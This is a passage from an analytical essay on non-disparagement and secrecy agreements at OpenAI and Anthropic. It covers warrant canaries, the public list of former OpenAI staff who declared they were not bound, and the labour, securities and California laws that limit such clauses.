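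The former employee from 2017 who asked permission to speak had run into this gap. They thought the email left them free to criticise OpenAI but not to say that OpenAI had released them. They could perhaps have written "I am under no obligation not to criticise OpenAI", since that describes only the present. OpenAI apparently did not mind people disclosing the release, since it gave permission when asked, but each person had to notice the problem and write in. The former employee admitted that they would have been more hesitant to speak if they had not thought to ask.

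This made it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had kept its word. People who had received an email might not feel free to say so, and people who hadn't could not complain about being left out, because they were still bound by the original duty of secrecy. One LessWrong commenter suspected that the company had quietly skipped its best-known safety researchers, since it could do so and still get headlines about releasing former staff. There was no direct evidence for this. Bloomberg's "majority" and OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements show that some people stayed bound, but don't identify them.

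### One signature or two

Barnes also pointed out that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. She had received what she called an informal email, and she did not know its legal status.

Other critics added that former employees had given nothing in return for the new promise, which can make a promise harder to enforce, and that it was unclear whether the sender of the emails had the authority to change contracts. If all of these objections were right, the release would protect former employees only as long as OpenAI chose to honor it.

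They probably overstate the danger. A rule requiring two signatures mainly protects each side from new duties imposed by the other. A company that gives up one of its own rights imposes no such duty, and courts are generally reluctant to let someone sue a person for relying on their written assurance that they would not. OpenAI had also made the promise publicly, through Vox and Bloomberg, so suing a former employee for criticism would have been embarrassing even if the company won. By then, Barnes had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

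Still, OpenAI had used an alarming contract to keep people quiet, and it undid that contract less formally than it had made it. It could have sent each former employee a one-page amendment, already signed for the company, that named the non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses and had a space for the employee's signature. Former employees would then have had a document to show a lawyer, or a new employer who asked.

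### Mutual agreements and tender offers

OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements has a plausible justification. If OpenAI released only the former employee, that person could criticize the company while it still had to stay silent about them. Someone with a mutual agreement had also probably negotiated for it, perhaps with a lawyer, and was in a better position than someone who had seven days to sign a standard form.

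Hilton's strong guess was that the exception applied only to the people who had left to found Anthropic, and perhaps a handful of others. If so, it affected very few people, but they included some whose opinions of OpenAI would have interested the public most. They had held senior jobs there and disagreed with its direction. Their criticism would also have helped their competing lab, so readers would have had to discount it somewhat. OpenAI could have offered to end the promises on both sides. It could at least have told everyone with a mutual agreement that they were free to mention it, which would not have exposed the company to any criticism.

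OpenAI promised in the emails not to cancel vested units, but it also said nothing about letting their owners sell them. Piper asked whether the company had used the threat to exclude people from tender offers, or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a rival, but not someone who had refused to sign, because the question was whether OpenAI treated people differently based on what they had signed or said.

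Piper wanted OpenAI to commit to letting people sell their units whether or not they had signed a document or criticised the company. One commentator wrote that if he were a former employee, he would sell everything at the next tender offer to remove the risk. OpenAI mostly fixed the problem in June by changing its tender-offer policy. For several weeks before that, former employees who had received a release email but still held units had good reason to wait before criticising the company.

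### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic first addressed its own agreements publicly in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote about them on the site. He was confident, based on private information, that the company had offered at least some employees a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to criticise it and never to tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as at OpenAI.

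Several people from Anthropic replied that they had signed no such agreement. One current employee had read his contract carefully before signing it and again a few days before commenting. Another commenter pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's employees had not seen their release until they left either. A former employee who had left in June 2023 gave more useful evidence, writing that the company had never offered such an agreement, so Anthropic had not asked everyone who left to sign one.

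People also asked Habryka how often this had happened and whether his source had broken a contract by telling him. He declined to answer either question, and said his refusal on the second was partly Glomarization, the practice of neither confirming nor denying something. The person who asked about the source disliked Anthropic's work but still wanted people to be able to trust each other's promises to keep secrets. OpenAI's agreement had become public through a man who refused to sign it, but if Habryka's source at Anthropic had signed, Anthropic's agreement became public through a broken promise.

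Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied under Habryka's post that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic now recognised that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would welcome safety concerns from them and would not enforce the terms if they raised any.

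Anthropic began its change ten days after OpenAI announced its own, according to McCandlish's dates. It therefore seems to have acted before Habryka's post, but only after OpenAI's agreements had become a scandal, and it kept quiet about its own agreements until someone else revealed them. One commenter thought Anthropic should have spoken up as soon as the OpenAI story broke. Another replied that legal changes take time and that Anthropic's problem was much smaller. That explains why the company needed weeks to revise its contracts, but not why it needed weeks to tell former staff that they could mention the agreements.

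Readers quickly noticed that his offer not to enforce the agreements applied only to safety, so Anthropic seemed to reserve the right to enforce them over everything else. One commenter asked why Anthropic, if it regretted asking people to sign, would not simply release those who had. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic employee, later reported that Anthropic had released him from his whole agreement.

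### The dispute over "unclear"

McCandlish had added that Anthropic regretted that some previous agreements "were unclear" on whether signers could disclose them. Habryka replied that this looked like "a straightforward lie". He was very confident that at least one employee had received an agreement that plainly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. Nanda then confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit that I could not discuss the existence or terms of the agreement", and he saw no way he could have misread it.

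Nanda also suggested that McCandlish might not have known about such agreements. McCandlish's sentence could have been literally true, because some agreements might have been unclear while others were explicit. But a reader who knew nothing else would have concluded that Anthropic had at worst written a few vague contracts, when Nanda's agreement was explicit.

In a further reply, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, whether or not a secrecy clause had previously prevented it. The reply was clearer for signers than OpenAI's emails, because it dealt with the secrecy directly and did not require them to ask permission. It was less satisfactory as an admission, because Habryka asked for a plain statement that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements,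 and McCandlish's double negative was an awkward way to provide one.

Habryka also disputed McCandlish's description of the practice as narrow, since Anthropic included it by default. Another commenter replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off, so a default in severance agreements might affect only a few departing employees. Habryka agreed that this would make McCandlish's statement much more accurate. He asked whether people who resigned had also received such offers, and on what conditions. The answer would have settled how narrow the practice was. McCandlish replied again but did not answer this question or give any numbers.

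The founder of another start-up offered some evidence that the clauses were standard. The severance templates he had received from an investor's human resources department and a well-known law firm both included non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, as did the first three he found online. Five templates are a small sample, but they make it plausible that a lawyer gave Anthropic these terms without anyone asking for them. In the law firm's template, though, the employee promised to keep the letter's "terms and contents" confidential. Nanda said his agreement also expressly covered its own existence, so if that wording came from a template, the template was stricter than the law firm's.

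Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, later wrote that at least one employee had asked the company to remove the non-disparagement clause and that it had refused. If true, this would weaken the defence that the clauses were mere boilerplate. A commenter in the 2024 discussion had thought it would be a fairly minor failing if a lawyer had added a standard clause unprompted and nobody had questioned it, but much worse if leaders had insisted on it after an employee objected. Samin did not name the employee or the person who refused, so the refusal may have come from a human resources manager following a policy rather than from a founder. His claim is a reason to ask Anthropic about the case, but too little is known to blame the company's leaders.

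### How the two companies compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company asked | Leavers generally, including people who resigned | People offered severance, and some staff outside the United States when they were hired |
| What refusing could cost | Equity already earned, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay |
| How the secrecy worked | A duty to keep the agreement's terms confidential | In Nanda's case, an explicit ban on discussing its existence or terms |
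| What came before the change | Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting | The OpenAI scandal, then Habryka's post |
| What signers were told | Most were free of the non-disparagement promise, or OpenAI did not intend to enforce it | They could disclose the agreement, and Anthropic would not enforce it over safety |

The financial pressure was much greater at OpenAI. The start-up founder described severance as typically a few weeks' or months' unearned salary. On a salary of $300,000, three months' pay is $75,000, less than 4 per cent of the $2 million that the engineer in the earlier example risked losing. She also had a claim to her units before anyone showed her the release, whereas a person who turns down severance gives up only something new.

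That comparison is slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because the people it asked may have needed the money more. An engineer who resigns often has savings or another job, while someone who unexpectedly loses a job may have rent to pay and no income, and could find $75,000 very hard to refuse. Even so, that person could decline without losing years of past earnings.

The difference in pressure matters less to outsiders. If a former employee has promised to stay silent and to hide that promise, a journalist is misled in the same way whether the company offered severance or threatened the employee's equity. For outsiders, the main difference was how many people signed. If only people who received severance signed, most former employees would be free to speak, so the silence of a large group would still be meaningful. But nobody outside Anthropic knew how many had signed, and until July 2024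 few had any reason to wonder.

The companies also started with different corrections. OpenAI began with the money, then ended most of the non-disparagement promises, but left some of the secrecy in place until people asked. Anthropic ended the secrecy for everyone at once, but at first promised only not to enforce the non-disparagement terms over safety. Anthropic's approach made a former employee's silence easier to interpret, since any signer could now answer a direct question truthfully. Former employees who wanted to publish a complaint about something other than safety were better served by OpenAI's approach.

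### What the companies have promised since

In May 2024, OpenAI committed to removing non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork". That wording covers the form an ordinary leaver receives, but it does not rule out such clauses in a specially negotiated agreement with a senior executive or a settlement with someone who has threatened to sue. Outsiders would be especially interested in what those people knew.

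A former OpenAI employee who commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had a time-limited non-solicitation agreement with Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, and no non-disparagement agreement with anyone. One person's contract can't establish what Alphabet asks of others, but it does show that a large AI developer let someone leave without a non-disparagement agreement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its public, voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 includes a rule on employee agreements. Anthropic commits not to hold current employees, former employees or job applicants to any non-disparagement promise that might "impede or discourage" them from speaking out about safety. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not prevent the signer from raising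 safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

The commitment on disclosure has no exceptions, so it rules out any clause that bars people from revealing that the clause exists. A former employee could tell a journalist, "I've signed a non-disparagement clause, and it doesn't cover safety." Anthropic could still keep other terms confidential, such as the amount of a severance payment.

The commitment on criticism is narrower, because it protects only safety concerns. Anthropic could still pay a dismissed manager not to complain in public about bullying or unfair pay. Some complaints would be hard to classify. For example, whether a former employee's claim that the company's leaders had misled investors about a product counted as a safety concern would depend on the product and the lie. Because the policy uses the word "discourage", a clause so vague that people kept quiet about safety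 for fear of breaking it would violate the policy, even if Anthropic never enforced the clause.

Anthropic has made a similar promise to the outside organisations that review its risk reports. Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as the design and cost of its models, but Anthropic will not otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of how it treated them during the review. As with the rule on departing employees, this matters because readers would learn very little from a reviewer who could publish only approval.

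Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy internally, by name or anonymously. When McCandlish mentioned the anonymous reporting line in 2024, an employee explained that people could reach it from a private computer, even after leaving the company. Reports went by default to McCandlish, who was responsible for the policy, or else to Daniela Amodei, a board member and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Commenters doubted that people would feel comfortable using the line to complain about McCandlish. Under the 2026 version, staff can choose between recipients, and any report about the person in charge of the policy must go to at least one board member. Internal reporting may help correct problems inside the company, but it can't replace the right to speak publicly, since outsiders don't normally see the reports.

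All of this depends on Anthropic continuing to follow a policy that it wrote and can change. A former employee would be safer with the same wording in her own contract, which the company could not alter without her agreement. The board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help keep it to its mission. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, so in principle anyone could see if it dropped the rule on non-disparagement. But Samin argues that Anthropic removed other commitments from an earlier version without listing this among the changes, so a reader would need to compare the full texts.

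## Public statements that one is not bound

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own corrections, and outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for them. Former employees can supply some of the missing information. Someone bound by a secret agreement is not allowed to say so, but former employees who are not bound can state that publicly. If enough of them do, the silence of the others becomes some evidence that they are bound. The idea comes from companies that receive secret government orders for their customers' data.

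### Warrant canaries

The FBI can demand customer records from a phone or internet company by sending a national security letter. No judge has to approve the letter beforehand, and it often comes with an order not to reveal that it exists. A company under such an order is in much the same position as someone who signed OpenAI's release.

A warrant canary is a regularly published statement that a company has received no secret government orders. *What is a warrant canary?*, a guide by the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the example of an internet provider that reports every six months that it has received no national security letters. If a letter arrives, the provider leaves that statement out of its next report.

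The method relies on it being easier for the American government to forbid speech than to compel a lie. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. EFF cites a ruling that New Hampshire could not require its citizens to carry the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. It knew of no court that had upheld an order to say something false, but no court had ruled in favour of a warrant canary either.

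Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, argued that a court should be very reluctant to let the government force a company to keep publishing a warrant canary that had become false. The government would have to show that nothing less drastic would protect its investigation, even though it already let some companies report the number of orders they received in bands such as 0 to 249. She conceded that a court willing to uphold the gag order under the strictest test would probably also allow the forced lie. Others thought judges would not tolerate canaries. Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, as saying that every lawyer his team had consulted thought a canary would fail.

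### The list of former OpenAI staff

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared on LessWrong on 30 May 2024, thirteen days after Piper's first story. It invited former employees who were not bound by OpenAI's terms to say so in a comment or an email. Its writers recorded the answers in a public spreadsheet.

Unlike a warrant canary, this doesn't require anyone to post a statement in advance and later take it down. In one commenter's example, two former employees, Bob and Joe, say that OpenAI has released them, which makes the silence of a third, Alice, more conspicuous.

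More than 500 former staff might have signed. The writers at first knew of three who had publicly reported being released, and later of five. A footnote says seven people in total had reported not being subject to the terms. It names four who had never been bound, including Kokotajlo, so the seven are probably those four and the original three. The total should have risen to nine when the number released rose to five.

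The first version of the post, preserved in a podcast reading, counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations, and named nine people in leading positions. Later edits removed four of the nine: Barnes, whom OpenAI had released, and three people who had never signed (Irving, Chris Painter of METR and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service). With these three included, about a dozen people are known not to be bound.

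The writers called the list incomplete. It could not show whom OpenAI had asked to sign, who had refused, or whom OpenAI had since released. Readers of the spreadsheet also could not tell someone who had never seen the post from someone still bound by the agreement.

### How much a silence reveals

Suppose half of all leavers are still bound, and each free person declares it with probability d. Out of 200 leavers, 100 are bound and silent, and 100 × (1 − d) are free and silent. The chance that a silent person is bound is therefore

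100 / [100 + 100 × (1 − d)] = 1 / (2 − d)

If one free person in ten declares that they are not bound, the probability that a silent person is bound is about 53 per cent, barely above the observer's starting estimate of 50 per cent. If eight in ten declare, it rises to 83 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate, as the last column shows.

| Share of free people who declare | Chance that a silent person is bound, if half of leavers are | The same, if a tenth of leavers are |
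|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 83% | 36% |
| 95% | 95% | 69% |

The OpenAI list falls below the top row. If a dozen of 500 former employees had said they were not bound and 250 still were, fewer than one in twenty of those not bound had spoken, and a silent person had a 51 per cent chance of being bound. If only 50 were still bound, the chance was 10 per cent. A dozen declarations could therefore not show whether OpenAI had released nearly everyone or only half.

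Piper gave better evidence on that question in the comments. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them told her afterwards that they were free. She could see nothing they had in common that would have led OpenAI to pick them out. Many others told her the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, apart from people with mutual agreements. Those who had signed earlier did not always get one, but they could be released by writing to the company. Her sample may have missed people too frightened to contact a journalist, but it is still much stronger evidence than the lack of public declarations, because she knew of many people who were free and had not said so publicly.

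The method therefore depends on a strong habit of declaring, which did not exist in 2024. Even when few people make one, a declaration helps readers interpret the opinions and silences of the person who made it, but it reveals very little about anyone else.

### Why free people stay silent, and other failures

Hilton suggested several reasons why so few people had mentioned their release. Some were still deciding what to say. Most did not want to attach their name to a controversy, and most had no wish to disparage their old employer, so they may not have thought their freedom to do so was worth announcing. Some legal ambiguity remained, and OpenAI still had other ways to retaliate. Others, like the former employee from 2017, may have thought the secrecy clause still stopped them from mentioning the release.

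One skeptic accepted this for ordinary staff but not for people in policy or evaluation jobs, who had a strong reason to clear up any suspicion. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released them all, if they had ever signed. The first version of the list gives the skeptic some support. Four of the nine leaders it named responded, a far higher rate than among former staff generally, so being named evidently makes people more likely to answer.

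It also puts them under pressure. The post publicly suggested that three people might be silenced when in fact none of them had signed anything. Someone who is bound is in a worse position, because they can't answer without lying or breaking a promise, and every colleague who declares that they are not bound makes it more obvious that this person is. Even if half of leavers are bound and eight in ten of the others say they are not, one in six of those who stay silent is not bound and is wrongly suspected.

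Asking everyone in a given kind of job is a fairer way to get most of them to declare that they are not bound. A commenter proposed that people taking independent leadership positions state that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. If a government institute required this of every candidate, it would single nobody out, and a candidate who could not make the statement would have a reason to seek a release before starting work.

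Contracts could also be written to defeat canaries. The First Amendment restrains only the government, and another commenter pointed out that a private contract can require someone to speak. It is less clear that a contract could require a statement both sides know is false, since a court might refuse to enforce it as contrary to public policy. The commenter found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie, but warned that future agreements might take canaries into account. People who post a statement before joining a lab face more legal risk than Alice. If they later sign a release that forbids disclosure "directly or indirectly", as OpenAI's did, the company could argue that deleting the statement breaches the release.

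A law can go further and forbid people to say that they are not bound. The Australian telecommunications statute (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to disclose the "existence or nonexistence" of a journalist information warrant. Such a warrant gives investigators access to data that could identify a journalist's source. A provider that has never received one may not say so, which makes a canary about these warrants illegal from the start.

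An employer can bind only people who sign something, but almost everyone signs an employment contract. If that contract forbade staff to reveal whether they later signed exit papers, Bob and Joe would have to stay as quiet as Alice. So would someone who had refused to sign the exit papers, as Kokotajlo did.

### Stale and vague statements

Warrant canaries have often failed for more mundane reasons. In September 2014 Apple stopped publishing a statement that it had not received one kind of surveillance order, and observers suspected that it had now received one. Wexler thought this was probably a false alarm caused by a new report format. In 2016 EFF and its partners closed Canary Watch, a project that monitored almost 70 canaries, and reported that many companies updated theirs late or not at all. Some disappeared and later came back unchanged.

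A company's explanation may not settle whether it has received a secret order. In *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died* (2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier described how SpiderOak's canary vanished and the company then said the canary had merely changed. He replied that a change is how a canary signals an order, so SpiderOak had either received one or misunderstood its own canary, and nobody outside the company could tell which.

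Former employees can avoid some of this by choosing their words carefully. Compare two statements:

- "I'm free to speak my mind about AI companies."
- "As of 5 December 2026, I have no agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that limits criticism or that I may not mention. This includes employment contracts, exit papers, severance agreements and settlements. I must still protect trade secrets. I will update this every January."

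Someone who had signed OpenAI's release could make the first statement sincerely. A person who thought, as Barnes had, that the clause did not cover reasonable criticism might well feel free to criticize the company. The statement also has no date, so a reader who finds it three years later can't tell whether it is still true.

The second is much harder to misunderstand. If its writer signs a secret agreement the following summer, she can let the statement lapse without deleting anything, and it remains true of the date it gives. First Look Media, The Intercept's parent company, planned to use its warrant canary this way, as The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015) explained. A missed January update would still be weak evidence that she had signed an agreement, because she might have forgotten to post it.

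Naming the kinds of agreement matters because restrictions do not always come in exit papers. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relayed a Washington Post report that staff at Google DeepMind in London were objecting to a non-disparagement clause that many had signed as a condition of employment. Someone who left could truthfully say "I signed nothing when I left" and still be bound. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Their request is reasonable, since Google's assurance has the same weakness as OpenAI's emails saying it did not intend to enforce its agreements.

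### Safeguards before anyone signs

A recruit can ask to see the exit papers before accepting a job, when she has no vested equity to lose and may have other offers. OpenAI's staff agreed in advance to sign a release they had not read, and a request for the text would have exposed the problem years earlier. Companies revise their forms, so she should also ask for a written promise that her own release will be no more restrictive than the copy she has seen. The DeepMind case is a reason to read the employment contract just as closely.

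Asking can be awkward, however. *Call on AI Companies* (2025) quotes an AI company insider who knew little about the employer's whistleblowing procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A recruit might worry that asking what she may say after leaving would make her look like a future critic.

If companies published their exit templates, recruits, journalists and officials could read what an ordinary leaver signs without having to ask, and they would no longer mistake a bound person's silence for contentment. Templates don't cover settlements or agreements negotiated with senior executives, so companies should also publish how many leavers signed different terms. They could do so without identifying anyone, for example by writing "In 2026, 140 people left and three signed different terms."

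A standing promise never to make a restriction secret would cover those three as well. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains such a promise for non-disparagement clauses. If a company keeps this promise, people who are bound can say so, and outsiders no longer need to guess who is bound from who has publicly said they are not.

Barnes favoured another idea, which she credited to Paul Christiano. A lab would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, which the lab would display beside the statements. She had safety commitments in mind, but a lab could also underline "We have no agreements that the signer may not mention." A single contradiction could then alert readers, whereas a canary works only if most people who are not bound say so. The lab would have to let former employees take part and promise not to punish them for it,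 and readers would need some way to rule out malicious contradictions.

### Campaigns for published policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, began a campaign asking the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Of the six companies it examined, only OpenAI had done so, after the outcry over its non-disparagement clauses. The campaign also asked for regular reports on how well the companies' internal whistleblowing systems worked, but none of the major companies published any.

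Publishing OpenAI's policy let outsiders find faults in it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that the policy gave little detail on protections and sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had updated the policy after Anthropic took similar steps. It also reported that an unnamed company had answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

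The minimum standard for these policies in AIWI's *AI Companies* covers who is protected, which kinds of wrongdoing count, how to report them, and what rights people have to go to outside bodies. A current employee with a safety concern needs to know all of that. But a company could publish all of it without publishing its exit templates, and still ask departing employees for a secret promise never to criticise it.

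## What the law allows and whom it protects

A company can ask departing staff for a promise that no court would enforce, and OpenAI may have done so. No court appears to have ruled on its release. OpenAI does not seem to have sued anyone over it, and the release required private arbitration of disputes, which seldom produces a public decision. Enforceability still matters because another company could copy the terms, and laws passed since 2024 address only part of the problem.

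### Would OpenAI's release have held up in court?

The release was weakest on consideration, because OpenAI gave departing employees only the units they had already earned. A promise to do what you already have to do usually doesn't count as consideration. Suppose a painter has finished your house and you owe her $5,000, but you say you will pay only once she promises never to criticise you. A court would normally decline to enforce her promise, because you offered her only money you already owed her.

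OpenAI could answer that its staff never owned the units outright. The holding company's agreement had always made them conditional on signing a general release, so silence was a condition of the original grant. This argument is strong for a routine waiver of legal claims but weak for a lifelong ban on criticism, which nobody had shown employees when they accepted the units. A court might keep the waiver and strike out the ban.

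The agreement required a release "acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI would say that this let it choose the terms. But most American states read a duty of good faith into every contract. A departing employee could argue that OpenAI was entitled to insist on a properly drafted waiver, but not to use the phrase to obtain something other than a waiver.

A small payment might have changed the result. Courts rarely ask whether each side got a good deal, so $1,000 in severance, or a promise by OpenAI not to criticise the leaver, could have been enough consideration. Anthropic's severance agreements are harder to challenge on this ground, because the company offered money the leaver was not already entitled to.

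California courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable. They look for unfairness in both how the contract was made and what it requires, and more of one can make up for less of the other. A departing employee could point to the standard form, the surprise, the short deadline and the unlimited damages. OpenAI could reply that its staff were highly paid, could afford lawyers and had other employers competing to hire them. State law gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's deadline of seven calendar days probably met that minimum, since seven days normally include five business days, but the law also requires the time to be reasonable.

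Courts might not enforce a company's power to take back equity after a breach. They often reject fixed penalties that bear no relation to the harm done, and losing $2 million over one blog post looks like such a penalty. But Delaware, whose law governs many American holding companies, gives businesses more freedom. In January 2024 its Supreme Court let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold deferred payments from former partners who had joined competitors, because they had agreed to that condition. OpenAI could have argued that its units were a similar conditional benefit. A former employee's best reply would be that Cantor Fitzgerald's partners could read the condition before they accepted it.

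Courts won't enforce a promise that violates public policy, such as a promise to hide a crime from the police. OpenAI's release left people free to talk to government agencies, so it avoided the clearest conflict with public policy. It's an open question whether public policy also protects a former employee's lawful opinion about AI safety.

Lawyers differ over how confident a signer could have been that the agreement was unenforceable. Beth Barnes received advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Bullock and Arnold (2025) were more cautious in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, writing only that there was "some chance" that a company would fail if it tried to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers. They added that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

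### The labour board's rule on severance agreements

The American rule that comes closest to banning self-concealing clauses is from a labor case about a hospital. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together over pay and working conditions, decided a case about McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had laid off furloughed workers and offered them severance agreements. The Sixth Circuit's opinion on appeal, *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), quotes a clause in which the worker accepts that "the terms of this Agreement are confidential". OpenAI's release contained a very similar promise.

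The Board held that an employer breaks the law by offering a separation agreement worded broadly enough to limit those rights, even if the worker never signs it and the employer never enforces it, as a judge explained in a later case, NLRB (2026). The Board also overruled two decisions from 2020 that had treated severance agreements more leniently. Marvin Kaplan, its only Republican member at the time, dissented from overruling them and called them "sound, pragmatic", according to HR Dive.

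In April 2026 the Board applied the rule to clauses even closer to OpenAI's. The case involved Prime Communications, a telecom retailer whose agreements barred departing employees from discussing the agreement itself. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026), the company expressly meant its non-disparagement clause to be "as broad as possible".

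Another case shows that an agreement can be unlawful even when the employer pays for silence. A radiologist left Valley Radiology in July 2023 still owing about $25,000 of her signing bonus. The practice offered to forgive the debt if she promised not to disparage it or disclose any details of the agreement, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology practice’s severance agreement is unlawful, National Labor Relations Board rules*. Unlike OpenAI's release, this agreement offered a real benefit, but a judge still found it unlawful in March 2026.

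The rule has large gaps at AI companies. Federal labour law excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss or direct others, so the law firm Fredrikson limited its advice on the decision to "nonsupervisory" agreements. An engineer with nobody reporting to her would probably be protected, but Jan Leike, who led a research team, probably would not. The people who see the most of a lab's safety work are therefore among the least likely to benefit.

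The law also protects speech about working conditions, but a danger to the public doesn't automatically count as a working condition. Researchers who complained together that managers made them skip safety tests would have a good argument for protection, while a former employee who thinks a model might help terrorists would have a weaker one. The overbroad clause may still be unlawful in her case, since the Board looks at what the wording could discourage, but she would normally have to file a charge within six months of the violation.

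It is also unclear how long the rule will last. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the hospital's case, upheld the result in September 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader standard. In February 2025 the agency's acting general counsel, who oversees its prosecutions, withdrew a predecessor's guidance on the decision. The withdrawal did not change the law, and a judge was still applying the decision that May, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). In the Prime Communications case, the Board kept the standard because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026).

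That obstacle had gone by late August 2026, when the Board had a Republican majority of three to one, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis (2026). On 26 August the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, confirmed that she had asked the Board to overrule McLaren Macomb in the radiologist's case. Carey's *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) instructs regional offices to keep applying the existing law in the meantime. In September the new majority overturned another 2023 decision, as Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) describes. McLaren Macomb appears to have survived into December 2026, but an employee signing an exit agreement now would be unwise to count on it.

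### The securities rule and the complaint about OpenAI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling it about a possible breach of securities law. This rule, Rule 21F-17, covers supervisors as well as ordinary staff. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. The rule also applies to privately held companies, and Whistleblower Network News reported in 2024 that the SEC had recently fined one.

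The same outlet, which campaigns for whistleblowers, went too far when it described restrictive NDAs as securities violations in themselves. The rule protects only communication with one agency about one kind of wrongdoing. A researcher could use it if she believed that her company had lied to investors about its safety testing, but it wouldn't protect her if she published an article calling the testing poor.

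A self-concealing clause has no force within those limits. A signer may show the SEC the whole agreement, which may be evidence of a violation. She can report anonymously if a lawyer represents her. If her information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, she may receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government to report a suspected violation of the law.

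In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI. According to The Washington Post, which obtained their letter, they alleged that staff agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The published exit release allowed people to talk to agencies, but the allegations can still be true because the complaint concerned several kinds of agreement, including those people signed while they worked there. If the allegation about consent was accurate, that requirement was a much clearer breach of the rule than anything in the release. According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

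### California's limits and the Speak Out Act

California has restricted secret agreements more than most states, mainly in response to sexual harassment scandals. Since 2022 its Silenced No More Act has barred employers from using separation agreements to prevent people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that restricts talk about workplace conditions must include a sentence stating the employee's right to disclose such acts.

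Under this Act, a former employee who reasonably believes that her manager broke the law may tell anyone, including a newspaper. The whistleblower laws protect disclosures to fewer audiences. But the Act covers only unlawful acts, so if a lab takes a dangerous risk that no law forbids, a non-disparagement clause can still stop her from criticising it.

The Act doesn't ban self-concealing clauses either. An employer may keep the amount of a severance payment secret. It may also hide other terms, as long as the secrecy doesn't prevent the employee from disclosing unlawful acts. A separate California law on settlements bars the parties from hiding the facts of formally filed harassment and discrimination claims, but it too lets them hide the amount.

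The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 is narrower still. It prevents courts from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses only in disputes over sexual assault or harassment, and only if the person agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. In those disputes, it also covers clauses that conceal the existence of a settlement. An employee who signed a broad clause on her first day could still speak about later harassment, but the Act would not protect her if she wanted to warn about a model's ability to help build weapons.

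### SB 53

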